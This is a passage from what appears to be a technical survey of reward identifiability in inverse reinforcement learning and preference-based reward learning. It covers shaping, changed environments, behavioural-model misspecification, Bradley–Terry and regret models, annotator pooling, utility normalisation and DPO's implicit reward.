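Magnac and Thesmar also found a quantity that does not depend on the future value of the reference option. It is the difference in value between two plans. The first plan is to take some option now and the reference option next, and the second is to take the reference option both times. Both plans then continue optimally. If the reference option is moving to A, then from A the first plan could go to B and back, while the second stays in A for two steps. The first plan earns 1 more under both R1 (1 + 0 against 0) and R2 (2 − 1 against 0). Both plans are in A after two steps, so their later rewards cancel.

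Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the economists' model and the entropy-maximising model make identical predictions when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice in economics, with matching mean and scale. If an agent picks A 27% of the time, the entropy-maximising model treats this as deliberate randomness, while the economists' model assumes that A was the better choice on each of those occasions for reasons the observer couldn't see. No amount of data on states and actions can distinguish these explanations.

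The discount factor is also unknown. Magnac and Thesmar note that for any model of a person who plans ahead, a model of someone who ignores the future fits the same choices. In the example, an agent with reward R2 and γ = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with reward R1 and γ = 0. Abbring and Daljord (2020) observe that empirical researchers therefore usually fix the discount factor in advance. They show that even an exclusion restriction, an assumption about which variables may affect current payoffs, does not in general determine the discount factor.

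### Choosing one reward from the set

An analyst who needs a single reward can add a rule that picks one from the feasible set. The usual rule in economics is to fix the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action, often at zero. In a well-known model of a manager who maintains buses, the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang shows how the rest follows. If the anchor action a₀ pays zero, the formula for the feasible set becomes

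V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′)]

with the average taken over the states that follow a₀. This equation has a single solution, and V then gives the reward of every other action.

In the example, the choice of anchor determines whether the analyst gets R1 or R2. Fixing the reward for moving to A at zero in every state gives R1, while fixing the reward for staying put at zero gives R2. Both choices seem natural, and both rewards fit the same 0.73.

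*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* covers a wider family of rules, which fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. An anchor is the special case in which the reference policy always takes one action. For each rule, exactly one reward in the feasible set satisfies it, so behaviour can never contradict the rule. The choice of rule determines which reward the analyst reports, but an analyst who uses an anchor is only assuming that the anchor action is worth zero to the agent.

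The assumption that the reward depends only on the current state is different, because data can contradict it. If the agent can move anywhere from either state, such a reward gives it no reason to choose differently in A than in B. An entropy-maximising agent with reward R3 picks B with probability 0.67 in A and 0.43 in B, which would refute the assumption. The agent that picks B with probability 0.73 in both states is consistent with the assumption, and the resulting reward is (0, 0, 2, 2), plus any constant.

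Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method behind two of the poor rewards in the maze experiment, relies on this assumption. It fits a score made of a reward part, which is meant to match the agent's reward, and a shaping part. Kang shows that when training succeeds perfectly in a deterministic environment, the score is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which one could estimate by counting the expert's choices. In addition to these conditions, AIRL is guaranteed to split the score correctly, up to a constant, only if the reward depends on the state alone and the possible moves link the states together closely enough.

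Finite data add ordinary statistical error. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks a representative reward by least squares and proves bounds on how fast the estimate approaches it. A small error in the probability of a rare action can become a large error in its logarithm. Suppose an observer sees an agent choose between two options 1,000 times in the same state. If the true gap between the options is 1, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.07. If the true gap is 5, the agent takes the worse option about seven times, and the standard error is about 0.39. More data would shrink these errors but would not show whether the anchor was right.

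### When the environment changes

The choice of representative greatly affects some predictions but not others. Suppose somebody forbids the agent to stay in B for two steps in a row. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that predictions after removing an option don't depend on the representative, because shaping changes the value of all the remaining options in a state by the same amount. Under this ban, every reward in the feasible set predicts that the agent will move from A to B with probability 0.62.

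Suppose instead that the door from A to B jams. The agent can still try to go through it but stays in A, and can still leave B. The reward depends on the state and the attempted action. The rewards in the table all fit the original behaviour perfectly.

| Rule for choosing the reward | Reward for (AA, AB, BA, BB) | Chance of staying in B, original | Chance of staying in B, door jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
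| Moving to A pays 0 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Staying put pays 0 | (0, 2, −2, 0) | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Reward depends only on the state | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The disagreement can also change which policy is optimal. The reward (0, 3, −4, −1) is also in the feasible set. With the door jammed, an optimal agent with this reward would leave B at once, because each failed attempt to leave A gives a reward of 3, while an optimal agent with reward R1 would stay in B. The rewards now disagree because shaping a reward of the form R(s, a) depends on the transition probabilities, which changed when the door jammed.

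The problem is worse if the reward may also depend on the next state, because successor redistribution then leaves the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities have changed, as on the slippery ground. Even a complete Q-function cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by successor redistribution. Skalse and colleagues conclude that neither a Q-function nor anything computed from one can guarantee that a learned reward will work under new dynamics. Requiring the reward to have the form R(s, a) rules out successor redistribution, but shaping alone can still make a prediction wrong, as the jammed door shows.

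### What a second environment adds

The same disagreement lets an observer learn more about the reward from a new environment. If the agent stays in B 73% of the time after the door has jammed, the observer can rule out R2 and (0, 0, 2, 2). Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if they differ in the right way, the agent has the same reward in both, and the observer knows the discount rates and transition probabilities.

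Suppose two rewards both fit the behaviour in both environments. Their difference must then be a shaping term under both sets of dynamics. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give the same reward. Constant potentials can always do this, so a constant remains unknown.

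Two environments can look different and still fail the test. Suppose they are two buildings, identical except that one door leads to room C in the first and to room D in the second. Any potential that is equal in C and D gives the same shaped reward in both buildings, so observing the second building adds information only about the relative value of C and D.

A change in the discount rate can also be enough to tell R1 from R2. An agent with reward R1 picks B with probability 0.73 at any discount rate, because both states are equally valuable to it. With reward R2, moving to B is worth 2 − 2γ more than moving to A, so the probability falls from 0.73 at γ = 0.5 to 0.55 at γ = 0.9. There are probably few cases in which an observer could watch two agents with the same reward and different, known discount rates.

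A deadline offers a more practical way to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that when a reward stays the same over time but the task ends after a fixed number of steps, behaviour in a single environment can identify the reward up to a constant. The observer learns from how the agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches, but must know what the final state is worth. In the example, two steps are enough to tell R1 from R2. If the final state is worth nothing, an agent with reward R2 picks B with probability 0.73 on the first step and 0.88 on the last, when the penalty for leaving B no longer matters. With reward R1, the probability is 0.73 on both steps.

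These theorems assume exact knowledge of the policies. Cao and colleagues point out that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward. For instance, changing γ from 0.5 to 0.51 would only lower the R2 agent's probability of picking B from 0.731 to 0.727. An observer would need to see about 50,000 choices for this difference to reach two standard errors.

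A second environment also makes it possible to check whether one reward can explain the agent's behaviour. In a single environment, some reward always fits, whatever the agent does. In the example, two environments give four probabilities, but the reward has only three unknown numbers once the constant is set aside, so there may be no reward that fits all four. If there is none, either the agent's reward has changed or the behavioural model is wrong.

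*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) examines the same question for several agents that respond to one another. For any one player, the others are part of the environment, so a change in their behaviour can help reveal that player's payoffs, just as a jammed door can. The analyst must also assume something about what each player expects the others to do. If a player has not noticed the change, its unchanged behaviour is weak evidence about its payoffs.

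### When the behavioural model is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, but nobody knows this about people. Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether a slightly wrong model of this process leads to only a slightly wrong inferred reward. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, which used many models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

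In the example, the harm from a wrong model depends heavily on which part is wrong. If the agent's β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred reward is twice the true one, up to shaping, and ranks all policies correctly. A mistake about the form of the noise is slightly more harmful. If an entropy-maximising agent has reward R3 and the observer assumes it is Boltzmann-rational, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policy, which is to alternate. However, on a scale where staying in A is 0 and alternating is 1, moving to B and staying there has a value of 0.81 instead of 0.75.

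Assuming perfect optimality is much riskier. The agent that picks B 73% of the time takes every action some of the time in every state. An observer who assumes that it takes only optimal actions must conclude that all actions in a state are equally good, so a zero reward again fits its behavior.

The observer can also be wrong about the agent's options. If an agent cannot leave B but the observer thinks it can, the observer will infer a strong preference for B. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, says that people's inferred preference for staying at home may reflect childcare, inaccessible transport or activities missing from the model. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found such errors could be catastrophic in some cases.

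Errors about discounting are harder to avoid, because psychological evidence suggests that people do not discount exponentially. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership for −1, exercise for −16 and then enjoy the results for 30. Going home at any point is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

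The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the first plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the reversal and never buys it. All three have the same reward and the same discount function. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and optimal behaviour could explain the naive person's unused membership only by inferring that the person doesn't mind buying a membership, or even enjoys it.

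Having the right model of the person doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is safe to use with a different discount function, such as exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that planning with it can fail even with unlimited data. Their theorem covers noisy versions of all three types, in nearly all environments with a bounded number of steps. Whatever the true reward is, another reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless the planner's γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away. With k = 1 that weight is 0.5. A planner with γ = 0.5 still gives a reward two steps away a weight of 1/4, while the person gives it 1/3, and Skalse and Abate show that this difference causes the same problem in some environments.

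### Can behaviour separate goals from irrationality?

One might hope to learn the behavioural model from the same data as the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper first released in 2017, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They treat a policy as the joint product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all biases and mistakes. Many pairs give the same policy. The agent that picks B 73% of the time might

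- have reward R1 and tend to choose what is better for it
- have the opposite reward, −R1, and tend to choose what is worse for it
- have a reward of zero and a planner that picks B 73% of the time regardless.

Observing the agent in more environments does not help with the second pair, because an agent that minimises −R1 behaves exactly like one that maximises R1 in every environment. This problem is deeper than the ambiguity Cao and colleagues resolved with a second environment, because they assumed the planner was known.

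Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a reasonable preference for simplicity cannot separate the true planner and reward from other pairs that would lead to high regret, so it does not exclude the second and third explanations, even though they seem contrived. Any planner and reward that together produce a policy contain enough information to compute it, so no pair can have a much shorter description than the policy itself. A pair that stores the whole policy in the planner and sets the reward to zero is hardly longer than the policy, and reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols. A realistic account of a person, which describes their values and biases separately, is not much shorter than these degenerate pairs and may well be longer.

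Another reply is that the argument would also rule out relying on simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. Physicists split what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and they too could put all the information into one half. Simplicity seems to work for them partly because they see the same laws at work in many systems. An analyst of human behaviour could similarly assume that many people share one planner and differ in their rewards. That assumption would count against the pair with a reward of zero, since the shared planner would have to store a separate policy for each person, but not against the reversed pair, since one could reverse the shared planner and everybody's rewards together.

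An assumption such as "people usually do better than chance at getting what they want" excludes the reversed pair. Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this kind normative, and hold that one cannot deduce them from observations alone. This one is modest, and few people would dispute it. Cases between the extremes are harder, such as whether someone who keeps buying gym memberships and going home wants to exercise. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps.

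All the pairs predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them doesn't matter to someone who only wants to make predictions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a forum post that builds on the paper, distinguishes prediction from working out people's preferences in order to satisfy them. The choice does matter for the second task, because an assistant that served the reward R1 would help the agent reach B, while one that served −R1 would keep the agent away from it.

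## What do preference comparisons reveal about a reward, and what do they assume?

Developers can ask a judge which of two options is better instead of inferring a reward from behaviour, and they get most of the rewards they use to train language models this way. The judge may be a person, or a language model applying written principles. Developers still need a behavioural model, in this case of the judge.

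### The Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model, every option has a score r, and the chance that the judge prefers x to y depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(x preferred to y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The chance of choosing x over y is 50% when their scores are equal, 73% when x is ahead by 1 and 88% when it is ahead by 2. Equivalently, the log odds of choosing x, log(P/(1 − P)), equal r(x) − r(y). So if the model is right, how often x is chosen over y measures the difference in their scores.

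A developer fits the scores by minimising the average of −log P over the judge's choices. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability that the current scores gave to the opposite choice, so surprising choices have the largest effect. If one option wins every comparison, widening its lead always improves the fit slightly, so its best score is infinite. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on large scores.

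The fitted scores have no natural zero, because adding a constant to all of them leaves their differences unchanged. The judge's noise sets their unit, since doubling the differences between scores has the same effect on the judge's choices as halving the noise. Scores are comparable only between options linked by a chain of comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that this limit also applies to language models, so a dataset that compares poems only with other poems can't establish how a poem ranks against anything else. Both responses in a comparison usually answer the same prompt, which leaves an unknown constant for each prompt. This constant is harmless because it amounts to potential shaping.

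### The older route from preferences to numbers

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that one can get numbers from preferences without assuming any mistakes, if the judge compares lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome some probability. The theorem needs four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the judge prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a judge who likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, likes p at least as much as r.
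- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same chance of a third lottery doesn't change which is better.

If a judge satisfies all four conditions, they act as though maximising the expected value of a utility function u. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

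Continuity also lets us measure u. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1, the utility of an outcome in between is the chance of the best outcome at which the judge is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Under R1, where staying in A is worst and moving to B and staying there is best, alternating has a utility of 2/3. The theorem gives a number to each whole trajectory, but writing that number as a discounted sum of rewards requires further axioms.

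Lotteries measure strength of preference by the risks a judge will accept, while the Bradley–Terry model measures it by how often the judge errs. The two measurements may not agree for a real person.

### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind of comparison would reveal about the reward if data were unlimited and the judge compared returns. For noisy comparisons, they assume Bradley–Terry noise of a known size.

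| What the judge compares | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|
| Fragments of trajectories, with noise | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Whole trajectories, with noise | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories | The same, plus positive scaling |
| Whole trajectories, without noise | At least as much as lotteries do, and sometimes more |
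| Fragments, without noise | At least positive scaling and rewards for impossible transitions, and sometimes more |

Noisy choices between fragments reveal the most about a reward. In the running example, a judge with reward R1 chooses the single step from A to B over the step from A to A 73% of the time. A judge with R2 does so 88% of the time, because the two steps' rewards differ by 2 under R2 and by 1 under R1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect choices between single steps, so determining that constant takes a comparison between fragments of different lengths.

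Choices between whole trajectories can't distinguish these two rewards. Under both, "move to B and stay" has a return of 2 and "stay in A" has a return of 0, so the judge prefers the first 88% of the time. If some trajectories also started in B, the judge could compare staying in B with staying in A, and would prefer staying in B 88% of the time under R1 but 50% under R2.

Training an agent in the same environment doesn't require the extra information from comparing fragments. Under the assumed noise, comparisons of whole trajectories already determine the ranking of all lotteries over trajectories, and therefore of policies. Comparing fragments helps if the developer wants to add the reward to another one or change the discount rate.

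### Why noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones

A judge who never makes a mistake reveals only which option is better, not by how much. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that this can leave the optimal policy undetermined. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The agent should take the risk if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a perfect judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so the judge's answers are the same for both rewards.

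Now suppose the judge makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 0.1, which multiplies each difference in reward by a tenth. The judge chooses safety over a loss 73% of the time. The judge chooses a win of 11 over safety 75% of the time and a win of 9 over safety 71% of the time, so comparing either rate with 73% shows whether the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

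In practice, the noise has to be large enough to observe. About 500 comparisons would distinguish 75% from 71% by two standard errors. With β = 1, however, the judge would wrongly prefer safety to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 choices, and to a win of 9 about once in 8,000. Few datasets are large enough to show that difference.

The judge's errors must also follow the pattern the model assumes. If the judge errs on 10% of all comparisons, however far apart the options are, the better option always wins 90% of the time and the answers again reveal only the order. If the judge instead adds normally distributed errors to each score, closer options produce more mistakes, but the Bradley–Terry formula converts them into the wrong differences. Suppose three options are one unit apart and the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of 1. The judge prefers each option to the next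 one down 84% of the time, and the top option to the bottom one 97.7% of the time. The log odds are 1.67 for each single step and 3.76 for both together, but Bradley–Terry requires the steps to add up, which would give 3.34. No Bradley–Terry scores fit these answers exactly, even though the judge has a consistent set of scores.

### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

When the options are stretches of behaviour, developers must also decide what the score measures. Most use the partial return, the sum of the rewards in the stretch. Knox and colleagues think people often judge by something else. In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because only the scrape has been penalised so far. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

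Their alternative scores a fragment by its regret, the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over its steps. An optimal step has zero regret even if it turns out badly. Likewise, if buying a lottery ticket is a mistake, buying a winning ticket has the same regret as buying a losing one.

In the running example, moving from A to B has a regret of 0 and staying in A has a regret of 1, under both R1 and R2. A judge who goes by regret therefore picks the move 73% of the time under either reward. If the size of the noise is known, such comparisons contain the same information as a Boltzmann-rational policy. They can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping and successor redistribution, but comparisons of partial return between fragments could.

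But regret preserves what matters for finding good policies. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret, with or without noise, identify a reward with the right optimal policies, even if the discount rate is unknown. Comparisons by partial return carry no such guarantee in three situations:

- The judge makes no mistakes, as in the gamble above.
- Episodes can end at different times and the fragments have equal lengths. A constant added to every reward then cancels out of each comparison, although it can make an agent avoid its goal. In the paper's grid worlds, the partial-return method did catastrophically badly without a correction for this.
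- Each fragment is a single step and the discount rate is unknown.

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rewards in a delivery game. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses a small amount on most moves. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences between short routes, given by 50 people. They scored each model's predictions by the average of −log P on held-out data, where lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, so regret predicted better, though neither model predicted people's answers closely. Regret also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from, but with larger datasets both models learned rewards that produced it.

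A developer might well fit partial returns to answers that people based on regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences. With unlimited data on single steps, and with zero regret fixed as the zero point, the fitted reward for each step is the negative of its regret. When transitions are deterministic, this equals R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s), which is the true reward after potential shaping with V\* as the potential. The mistake leaves the optimal policy unchanged. When transitions are random, however, the regret is an average over the transition probabilities, so the fitted reward may no longer be right if those probabilities change.

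People can also learn to judge differently. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's preferences follow either partial return or regret, while keeping the game's reward fixed. People's answers followed the chosen quantity more closely when they were shown its value for each route, and also when they were trained to calculate it. When people trained in one game and judged another, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a new game was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings.

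After people were trained in the partial-return model, their answers followed it more closely, but the rewards fitted to those answers did comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most chatbot feedback concerns a single response, where the differences between the models of preference largely disappear. Those differences would return if people compared long conversations or the work of agents.

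### Answers that no single score fits

Suppose people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, each time by 90% to 10%. These majorities form a cycle, so no utility function can agree with all three. A Bradley–Terry model can still be fitted to the data, but it gives the three options equal scores and so predicts an even split on every pair.

Milder inconsistencies are harder to notice. If a single score explains the answers, the log odds of choosing A over C must equal the log odds of choosing A over B plus those of choosing B over C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that uneven attention can break this rule even when the judge has a consistent reward. For example, a hurried judge may choose almost at random when one response has a serious flaw that is hard to spot. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such choices would score the two responses as almost equally good.

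In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. At one setting of the noise, the judge picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because only the difference between B and C is easy to see. Although the judge favours the better option in every pair, the fitted scores put B above A, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the error.

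Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between responses from two language models. After filtering, the data covered 32 models and 15,001 votes. The part of the log odds that no set of scores could reproduce was 4.2% of the total. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and rarely as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008). The practical loss was tiny, at most 0.0034 bits per vote. Xing notes that pooling different voters and prompts could also explain the result. Noise with a different distribution could too, as the example with normally distributed errors shows.

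Forced choices create another problem, because they impose the completeness axiom on a judge who may have no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters when the judges are language models. It ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, twice for each of 24 models, once by the model's stated preferences between values in the abstract and once by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

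When the models had to choose every time, the agreement between their stated and revealed preference rankings varied widely. Letting them answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and dropping those answers, raised the rank correlation for one large Llama model from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well pushed the correlation close to zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained. A gap between stated and revealed preferences may therefore come largely from which answers the models are allowed to give. Mahajan and colleagues suggest modelling neutral answers instead of discarding them.

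### Pooling people who disagree

Reward models usually learn from many people's answers at once, with no record of who gave which answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others.

At the best fit (ignoring the small penalty), each option's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its actual win rates. An option's predicted total rises with its own score and otherwise depends on the same list of scores for every option, so of any two options, the one with the higher win rate must have the higher score.

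Suppose 60% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Then 60% prefer X to Y, the same 60% prefer X to Z, and everyone prefers Y to Z.

| Response | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| X | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.7 |
| Z | 0.2 |

Y gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer X to Y. This happens for the same reason as in Xing's example, where B overtook A because it beat C by a wider margin. The result also depends on which pairs the developer asks people to compare. If nobody had compared Y with Z, X would score highest, because it wins both of its comparisons by 60% to 40%.

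Whether Y is the wrong choice depends on how much people care, which these rankings don't show. Suppose the majority values X, Y and Z at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Y then has the higher average, by 0.94 to 0.6. With the same rankings but values of 1, 0.1 and 0 for the majority and 0.8, 1 and 0.9 for the minority, X has the higher average, by 0.92 to 0.46. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of learning from such comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities. A method can recover it under favourable conditions, for instance if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option.

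One example of an unfavourable case is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about a grant for poorer students, but a minority badly needs that information. Trained on the pooled reward, the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport. If the 60% claimed to rank the responses X, Z, Y, the average win rates would become 0.6 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0.5 for Z, and X would win.

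Differences between annotators' instructions can have the same effect as differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. On prompts meant to trick a chatbot into causing harm, a reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

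Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response, so that disagreement appears as a wide spread. Judging responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution cut the rate to 13.4% for their best model. That model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both sets of labels.

Comparisons alone don't fully determine such distributions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that with normal distributions, the choice probabilities stay the same if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number, or if a constant is added to every mean. Asking whether each response is above each of two fixed standards removes the ambiguity. For example, if 84% of judgements put a response above a standard set at 0 and 50% put it above one set at 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation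 is about 1.

If a developer records who gave each answer, the model can include how far to trust each person. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that comparisons by several experts can determine both the reward and the trust, up to an affine change. Reversing the reward and distrusting everyone who was trusted before fits the answers equally well, which is one of the remaining ambiguities and is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning. Training finds the right version only under certain conditions, including that most of the experts are reliable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends identifiability results to several objectives at once, with four possible answers to each comparison. The fitting problem is then no longer convex, so a learner may settle on scores that are only locally optimal.

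### No common scale between people

Even if we knew each person's utility function exactly, we would still not know how to combine them. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have an arbitrary unit for each person, so these utilities don't establish whether one person's preference for coffee over tea is stronger than another's for beer over vodka.

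Error rates don't provide a common unit for comparing strength of preference between people either. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The differences in angle were the same for everyone, but the slope relating them to the log odds of a correct answer varied sixfold between people. Bradley–Terry scores fitted separately to each person's answers would therefore make the same difference look six times as large for one participant as for another. Treating such scores as strength of preference would give careful people more influence than careless ones.

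Range normalisation rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds them up. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) compares this to giving everyone one vote, and notes that nobody gains influence by having larger numbers. If everyone's utilities for X, Y and Z are evenly spaced, the averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the same as the Borda result.

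The main problem is that the outcome depends on which options are listed. Suppose an option W is added that is so bad for the 60% that the gap between X and Z is only a tenth of the gap between X and W. The 40% value W and Z equally. On the new scale, the majority's values for X, Y and Z are 1, 0.95 and 0.9, and the averages across both groups become 0.6, 0.97 and 0.74. Adding W moves X from second place to third, even though nobody ranks W first.

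One response is to leave out options that are worse than some other option for everybody. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) takes each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the options where nobody can do better without somebody doing worse. In this example, that excludes W. It also excludes Z, because everyone prefers Y to Z. X then beats Y by 0.6 to 0.4, so changing which options set the scale has changed the winner.

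MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of each person's utilities across the options, which they argue comes closest to giving everyone an equal say. Suppose one person likes 50 out of 100 options equally and is indifferent among the rest, while another likes only one. Range normalisation gives both people a gap of 1 between the options they like and the others. Variance normalisation makes the second person's gap about five times the first person's, which compensates for liking fewer options.

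*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) raises two objections to variance normalisation. First, calculating a variance requires choosing a probability distribution over the options. This choice could matter a great deal for chatbots, whose possible responses are practically unlimited. Second, the paper shows that one party can expect to lose from a compromise based on variance normalisation, and so would have reason to refuse it.

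*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) finds that several established ways of combining preferences amount to putting utilities on a common scale and adding them up. They differ in the scale they use. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about this line of work, any normalisation that always leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or is open to lying. Range normalisation is open to lying in the example with three responses. If the 60% claim that Y is as bad as Z, X beats Y by 0.6 to 0.4.

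## Can a language model be read as a reward function?

When developers train a language model on a fitted reward, they convert the reward into a policy. For the usual kind of training, a short formula reverses this conversion. It uses the finished model's probabilities to compute the model's implicit reward, which is a reward function for which the model would be the best possible policy. The formula always gives a reward function, but whether it is the one the developers used depends on how the training went.

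### The best policy under a penalty

In RLHF, the language model π earns a reward r(x, y) for its response y to a prompt x. It pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually a copy of itself from before this stage of training. Training tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × D(π, π_ref)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π gives. D is zero when the two models have the same probabilities and positive otherwise, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

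The solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

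Putting this expression into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves β log Z(x) − β × D(π, π\*) for each prompt. The policy affects only the second term, which is zero when π equals π\* and negative for every other policy.

The equation for r also lets us convert a language model into a reward function. We can compute its first term from just the two models' probabilities, and its second term depends only on the prompt. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and β = 1.

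| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 1.359 | 0.5 |
| Optimal probability | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Implicit reward, log(optimal/reference) | 0.380 | −0.620 |

The implicit rewards of the two responses still differ by 1, but both are 0.620 too low. This difference from the true rewards is log Z(x), which can't be calculated from the probabilities.

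*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this inverse. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in score, so the unknown log Z(x) cancels when a judge compares two responses to the same prompt. A developer can therefore use β log(π/π_ref) as the score and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) thus produces a policy and a fitted reward in one model. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for conventional RLHF at its best setting.

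### Equivalent rewards when each prompt gets one response

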